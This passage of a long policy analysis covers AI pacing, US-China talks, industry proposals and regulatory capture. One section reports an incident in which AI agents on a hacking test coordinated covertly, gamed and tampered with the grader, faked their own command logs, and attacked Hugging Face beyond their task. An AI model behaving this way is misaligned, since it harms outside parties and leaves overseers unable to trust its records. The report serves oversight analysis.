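4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the buildings.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

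Developers would struggle to protect themselves. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it.

In the game, sabotage lowers the score for racing alone. If sabotage works with probability s and leaves the racer with nothing when it does, racing alone scores 4(1 − s) on average. This falls to 3 when s is 25%, so saboteurs could fail three times in four and still remove the incentive to race alone. But this calculation leaves out any retaliation by the racer.

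Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object that the arrangement is stable only while countries can monitor and interfere with each other's projects. A developer's security would have to keep out criminals but still let in a foreign intelligence service. The arrangement would become unstable if a company reached the highest of RAND's five security levels, or if a new method allowed frontier models to be trained on far fewer chips. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

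Hendrycks and colleagues reply that frontier training still takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, and that the threat of attack gives countries a reason to be open. If a government can show that a data centre only serves ordinary customers, the centre is less likely to be attacked. They therefore recommend inspections, possibly by AI systems that report a verdict without revealing secrets. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

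This deals fairly well with visibility, but it doesn't settle when to strike. A missile launch is obvious, whereas AI models improve gradually, and no single training run clearly crosses the line. A country that waits for proof may act too late, but striking early may start a war over a harmless project.

Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Training runs often fail on their own, which helps the saboteur hide, but a developer that mistakes sabotage for a bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve. It may also blame its rival for a real bug and retaliate. Clear rules about escalation would reduce this risk, but the two governments would have to agree on them and on inspections. The scheme would then require considerable negotiation, although Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because it avoids "lengthy treaty negotiations".

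### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under Biden's successor, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation entirely rejected global governance of AI. The United States was apparently still willing to talk with China alone. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that the two leading AI powers need to work together on developing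 and governing the technology. A commentary from Fudan CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

China and the United States may want different things from their AI talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the Geneva round as one way to steady the overall relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The climate precedent is a little worrying, because China suspended those talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

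When Xi visited Washington in September, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The two countries agreed to hold another round of talks by November and to set up a hotline for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

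The hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, though it would not slow anyone down. If agents like those that escaped from OpenAI in July broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Researchers at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warn that governments could easily misread AI cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A phone call would help only if the two sides had already agreed what counts as an incident and who has to report it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, also proposes regular exchanges of information and a joint review after each incident.

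Trump soon made clear that he wanted little further cooperation with China on AI. On 26 September he said that America "is not going to be putting on brakes", explaining that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety at the start of October, when he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

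A country behaves this way in the game if it expects to win. That would make more sense if the American lead were long, but among publicly available models it was about three months in December. Amodei also wants America to stay ahead, but he has called for global coordination. A joint slowdown is more attractive to China because it is behind, so Xi's warm words are weak evidence that he would accept the drawbacks. Admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence, but the September agreement does not commit either country to this.

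The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on rented chips took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still reached an understanding on military AI, which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described in two different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

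The first version would require a person to take part each time an AI system chose a target, while the second would let a general approve an offensive and leave the rest to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It is also hard to verify, since an inspector who examined a drone would not learn whether somebody had approved its last strike.

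Chinese specialists recommend narrower agreements. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests finding red lines that both sides can accept. It recommends starting the wider dialogue with misuse by criminals and terrorists, especially hacking and biological weapons. This seems sensible, because neither government gains when a terrorist gets a pathogen, so neither has much reason to cheat. But it would not address the race between the two governments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

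### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other countries have tried to reach an agreement without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

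The promise about alerts could still be useful because two of the leading developers signed, and a company can warn others that its agents have escaped even if its government hasn't signed. But the wording "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outsiders may test its models, and a company that slowed down to honour the Paris Call would have no assurance that Google would do the same.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing the risks of AI within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments. A year would be enough for a declaration of principles but is very short for a binding treaty with inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty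 came more than two decades after Hiroshima. The United States could join a formal treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate approved it, and the president, who would have to submit it, has rejected global rules.

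## The industry's pacing proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

With a treaty far off and Congress still drafting legislation, the most detailed plans for slowing AI in 2026 came from the companies that build it. Critics on the left and the right suspect these companies of wanting rules that benefit themselves. That suspicion is more plausible for some of these plans than for others. Some are promises that a company can drop at any time, while others are laws it wants Congress to pass.

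### Why company leaders changed their minds

Amodei wrote in September that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

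One was speed. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In *AI*, a newsletter article about Amodei's proposals, Parekh (2026) describes three stages of this recursive self-improvement. In the first, people design the experiments and AI helps. In the second, AI does most of the work while people supervise. Parekh thinks the industry is now at this stage. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with nobody involved. Outsiders can't easily check how far along a company is, because only the company knows how much of its research its models do.

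Amodei's other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He thinks a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage.

### How the agents attacked Hugging Face

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and two of its staff investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, and OpenAI published 37 pages of its own the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

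In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

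Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that other agents were installing software from the same internal store, and one of them started leaving messages there by creating folders. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

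Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their own records and tamper with the grader. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

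The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined it. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues to how the grader worked rather than for the answers. Many recognised in their own reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. The attack subsided on 12 July after a large number of runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once.

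METR also found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The fakes were all small, but this may be the most worrying detail in the report because developers use such records to supervise agents.

The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

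Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One investigator, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

The evidence for coordination and deliberate cheating is strong. The botnet forecast is much more speculative, and Amodei presents it as a worry. The agents were trying to score well on a test, OpenAI had given them a hacking task, and some people see the episode as an ordinary security failure. But an everyday goal and a badly built test were enough to cause an attack on an outside company, and AI developers run many tests.

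### From the employees' letter to a draft law

In their July letter, the employees asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei hoped pacing would gain "an extra year or two" for work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability.

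On 30 November he turned the plan into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
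- Evaluators would work inside the companies, as some bank supervisors do inside banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Above set levels of capability, a company could not train or release a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the most original of these, and some simple arithmetic shows what it would do. Suppose a new model lets a company do research k times as fast as its previous model did. During a wait of W days, the company does work that would have taken W/k days with the new model. The wait therefore delays the next model by

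W − W/k = W(1 − 1/k)

If the new model speeds up research by 10%, a 75-day wait delays the company's research by about 7 days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the delay is about 38 days. The rule would hardly affect a company whose models contribute little to research, and would delay a company most when self-improvement was fastest. It can't stop runaway self-improvement, only slow it, because the delay can never exceed the wait.

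A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. Anthropic's version of the wait allows safety and security staff to use the new model at once. That is sensible, but a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks may also make it better at them, so somebody would have to decide which research counts as safety.

### What the companies have done so far

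Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would delay its next model by a week if the new model doubled the speed of research. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, mostly to protect the weights better and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also almost half the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed in December. Parekh adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

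OpenAI has twice paused some of its training, and both times it decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

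On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which had published its own draft code two weeks earlier, was not among them. The accord calls for four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks the internal team's work, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

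Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger, and the accord's two internal layers would mostly add more such people. An outside auditor would help only if someone had to act on its findings.

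Embedded evaluators have advanced furthest of these ideas. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

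METR's work on the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what such evaluators can achieve. Its investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, but they read private reasoning that no outsider could otherwise have seen and published findings that embarrassed the company. OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public, but METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

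METR also admits that the investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks it to be. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that America's transport accident board has. If companies did not, the commenter wrote, lawmakers should consider making such investigations compulsory after serious incidents.

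| Measure | Whom it binds | By what | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Anthropic's wait and training delay | Anthropic | Its own decision | Anthropic, and perhaps its embedded evaluators | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Its own decision | OpenAI | Bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Public promises and agreements with the evaluators | The evaluators | A critical report |
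| White House accord | Six companies | A voluntary promise | Company staff, an outside auditor and the board | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's five principles | Companies at or near the frontier | A law, if Congress passes one | The government, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government or testers could block training or release |

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so the obvious solution is for them all to slow down together. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts tend to treat an agreement between rivals to limit output much like price fixing, and an agreement to delay better products could look similar. A guilty company can be fined $100 million,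 its managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

Such deals are legally suspect for good reason. Suppose several AI companies each train an expensive new model every six months. If they all agree to take eight months, each trains a quarter fewer models a year and sells its old ones for longer. Customers get better models later, while the companies save a lot of money. The agreement could therefore work as a profitable cartel even if the companies sincerely meant it as a safety measure.

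Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition was dangerous. In a 1969 case that is even closer to pacing, the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of using their joint work on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled.

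AI companies can still legally slow down individually, share safety research, and jointly ask Congress for a law that makes them all wait. The right to petition the government protects even requests that would reduce competition, and if Congress set the waiting period, the companies would not need to agree on one themselves. The government could also sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It did this in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But Trump has rejected a slowdown, so he would be unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

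*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and explains how companies could hold safety talks without one. From the right, The Patriot Post's column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend the law so they can "form a cartel". These are good arguments against a broad exemption, but they are weaker against one that covers only training schedules and safety tests, requires officials to attend every meeting, and expires after a year or two.

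### The capture argument

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defines regulatory capture as industry steering regulation to its own advantage, and warns that AI safety laws carry a big risk of it. Critics argue that established companies gain from costly rules, and that the established AI companies are helping to write the rules for AI. They conclude that the rules will serve those companies rather than the public.

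The argument for the first premise is mostly about fixed costs. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. The large company may welcome the rule because it keeps out the small one. The economist Bruce Yandle explains in Reason why such rules can also be popular. He calls his theory "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists gave the bans a moral purpose, and the bootleggers made money from them. In Yandle's view, Sam Altman's talk of protecting people from AI supplies the moral purpose for AI regulation.

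The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the same column that ran in The Patriot Post, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US agency that never approved a new trunk carrier, or major airline, in 40 years. The example is damning, but the board regulated fares and routes. Other officials regulated aircraft safety, and flying became much safer. Capture is more likely when an agency decides who may enter a market than when it sets rules for everyone in it. A power to block models falls somewhere between the two, because an agency could use it to keep out a new competitor.

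The second premise is also largely true. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, sets out the company's preferred rules, and Anthropic has drafted a bill. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, which led to a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy.

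AI companies can capture regulators without bribing anyone. They know more about AI than officials do, so they can choose which dangers officials hear about first. Delay also helps them, because the industry may be rich enough to block the best rules by the time anyone knows what they are. Fear of capture is therefore not a good reason to put off regulation.

The record of AI lobbying complicates the claim that AI companies want costly rules to keep out competitors. In 2023, while Altman was publicly asking for regulation, OpenAI was lobbying European officials to lighten the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, as TIME reported that June. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. Companies with that aim should have welcomed both laws. The evidence better fits a different kind of capture, in which companies accept regulation in principle and then weaken the rules.

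Critics who accuse the industry of regulatory capture draw opposite conclusions from the charge. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, wants fewer rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that he also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Yet he welcomed the White House accord, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Because the accord leaves the companies to supervise themselves, his position makes more sense as opposition to binding rules than as concern that the companies have too much influence over their own supervision.

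Karpf wants stronger rules, but he does not want AI companies to write them. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and could change whenever they got in the company's way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires them to be there and can impose large fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In The New Republic, Noah likewise rejects leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

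Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators has a partial answer in the Hugging Face investigation. METR took no payment for it, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. The absence of a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the attraction of a better-paid job or the need for another invitation.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

The best evidence for the capture argument is a bill that Anthropic wrote. On 16 October, Politico reported that the company had drafted a law overriding state rules. Politico had obtained the confidential draft and cited three people with knowledge of the effort. Reports of the bill in early December trace back to that story. In Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Anthropic said the bill represented proposals it had published earlier in the year.

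According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would override some state AI laws. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

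These terms would have been of little use in July. By Amodei's own account, the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. To block the models responsible, officials would have had to show that far worse harm was foreseeable and imminent.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under current law. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the technology critic Brian Merchant called the draft "a bad joke". *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

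Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see its proposals written as a bill. He said the draft left out things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that lawmakers can still infer from a draft what a company would settle for. He is right, because Congress was unlikely to add much that the most safety-minded company had left out. Anthropic promised to revise the draft within days of the leak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

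Amodei answered more fully in the November essay, where he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that companies that obey the law should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. The October draft is consistent with that request only if one considers the draft rigorous. The November version asks for more regulation and gives up most of the protection from state laws. Critics seem to have moved Anthropic a long way in six weeks, which is some evidence that the company doesn't simply get the rules it wants and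 that outsiders need to read the drafts.

### Whether the motive matters

A company can profit from a good rule. Locksmiths have an interest in telling people to lock their doors, but the advice is still good. Opponents of pacing have interests too. Nvidia earns more when AI companies buy more chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented when other industry leaders supported Amodei's September plan. Rejecting arguments because the people making them have an interest would mean rejecting most of the arguments on both sides.

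Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that an earlier Anthropic proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". The later training delay is some evidence against this view. But Amodei's sincerity matters less than what a law would require, because the law would still apply if he left the company or changed his mind.

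Motive still helps identify which proposals need closer scrutiny. Congress can't easily check whether a 60-day wait is long enough, so it has to rely partly on what companies tell it. It can reasonably trust them more when they ask for something that costs them money. Amodei also asks for tighter export controls, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic very little. The controls may be good policy, but his support is weak evidence that they are.

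Defenders of the plan reply that it would most restrict those who proposed it. This is clearly true of several principles, since a start-up far from the frontier would face no tests, evaluators or waiting period. Whether it is true of the waiting period depends on how the law defines "significantly more capable". If the phrase means better than any existing model, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals can use the time to catch up. If it means better than the company's own previous model, every frontier company has to wait, and their ranking stays roughly the same. Anthropic's voluntary rule applies to models that advance the frontier, which is closer to the first meaning. A law with the second meaning would protect whichever company was ahead when Congress passed it, which Karpf thinks would be Anthropic.

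Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan, according to Parekh. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected the wait and the delay to cost them much. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception elsewhere as "chilly", which would be surprising if the whole industry stood to gain from it.

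### Telling capture from public interest

A rule's design is a better guide to whether it is regulatory capture than who proposed it. Five tests distinguish Amodei's plan from the accord fairly well.

| Test | Amodei's November principles | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Does it spare small developers? | Yes | Yes, but only the six signatories will discuss the standards |
| Who appoints the auditors? | The government would test models or license the testers; the choice of embedded evaluators is unsettled | The companies |
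| Can it stop something its authors want to do? | Yes | Only if a company stops itself |
| Can states and courts go further? | Yes, in most areas | Yes |
| Can the public see the results? | Serious incidents, at least | Reports go to the board |

Amodei's plan passes most of these tests on paper. The October draft would have done worse, because it overrode some state laws and set a high bar for blocking a model. The accord does little to keep out competitors, so it isn't the kind of capture that free-market critics describe. Its weakness is that the companies control every stage of the checking. The accord could become a problem if Congress turned the signatories' standards into law without consulting anyone else.

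Exempting small developers only partly protects competition, because a challenger would have to comply once it reached the frontier, which is when it would begin to threaten the leaders. Some of this burden is unavoidable, since a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of its developer. A fair law would at least give newcomers free government testing, so that the leaders' larger budgets gave them no advantage there.

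Auditors matter most because almost everything else in the plan depends on them. Anthropic's October draft barred payments that depended on an evaluator's results, but that rule would not have disqualified Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and no contract had to tie payment to the result of the audit. Andersen knew that a client could take its business elsewhere. Evaluators would face the same pressure if AI companies could choose among registered evaluators and drop a strict one.

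A government could remove that pressure by assigning evaluators itself and charging the companies a fee. American national banks already pay fees to be supervised by government examiners. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue for a new expert agency because the government has spent decades stretching old laws to cover new technology. Such an agency could assign the evaluators, but it would still need to be willing to act on their findings. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed in March 2023, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time.

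## Resilience as an alternative to control

Export licences, waiting periods and embedded evaluators all depend on controlling a few companies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society should rely less on such control and prepare better for its failure. They first made this case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but only over decades, because factories and offices had to reorganise before they could benefit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their core argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when a company develops it, so people can shape the result at many points along the way.

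### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue most fully against nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium was a bottleneck. They see no such bottleneck in AI, because the main techniques are public and rivals match the leading models within months. Sastry and colleagues would answer that advanced chips are a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chip controls as a fairly modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about, but those controls do little to stop someone from downloading a finished model or paying to use one.

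A government serious about nonproliferation would therefore have to go further, restricting open-weight models and then paid access to capable closed ones. It might end up approving each release or limiting where researchers could move. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters to say where they would stop. One of their own examples suggests that legislatures can limit such restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime.

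Advocates of resilience also worry that control would concentrate power. If only a few approved companies and agencies have the best AI, everyone else depends on them for protection as well as for products. And controls that rely on a single choke point can fail all at once. One discovery that made training much cheaper could give thousands of people a dangerous capability, in a society that had relied on those controls and built few other defenses.

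The last step depends on the assumption that controls make governments neglect other defences. They might, but a government could also pursue controls and other defences together, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is also less absolute than their slogans, since they accept that testing models before release could help if it gave defenders more time.

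In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary written for a reading group, Shin lists four kinds of measure that they recommend for building resilience:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political capacity that other defences need
- taking steps that help however AI turns out
- taking steps that help only if AI stays under human control

The fourth kind of resilience measure includes releasing open models so that more people can use them for defence. This would be a serious mistake if AI turned out to be uncontrollable, so part of the programme depends on the forecast that AI will remain controllable.

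Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience has a political weakness, because it depends on coordinated work that the American government is not known for. A president can restrict a company by signing one order, but hardening a country's hospitals and power grids requires money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and work by thousands of local organisations.

Their theory also has an internal problem. They expect AI to transform the economy slowly because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation. But defenders mostly do, since organisations like hospitals and water companies take years to change their systems. If adoption is as slow as they expect, they should be more worried about defence.

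### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, offers a way to combine some delay with a lot of defence. She distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns whoever has the best AI at the moment, and governments can pursue it by monitoring the few largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, and it gets harder to pursue every year because the ability keeps getting cheaper.

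She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nonproliferation would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner agrees with supporters of nonproliferation that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, and criticises open-source advocates who show that controls won't work but go no further. She instead proposes treating the delay before a dangerous capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", which begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have the capability and ends when it is widely available. Governments can make the buffer start earlier by forecasting better and end later by modestly delaying open releases.

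How much a buffer is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose the number of systems open to a new kind of attack halves every h months once people start fixing them. After a buffer of B months, the share still exposed is

2^(−B/h)

After a six-month buffer, an industry that halves its number of vulnerable systems every three months has 25% of them left, while one that takes two years to halve them has 84% left. Extending the buffer by three months would reduce these shares to 12.5% and 77%. If the slower industry instead doubled its repair speed, 71% would remain, so faster repairs would help it more than the longer buffer. Doubling repair speed always has the same effect as doubling the buffer. This supports Toner's emphasis on defence, but it also shows that a short delay does little for the slowest organisations.

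### A buffer in cybersecurity

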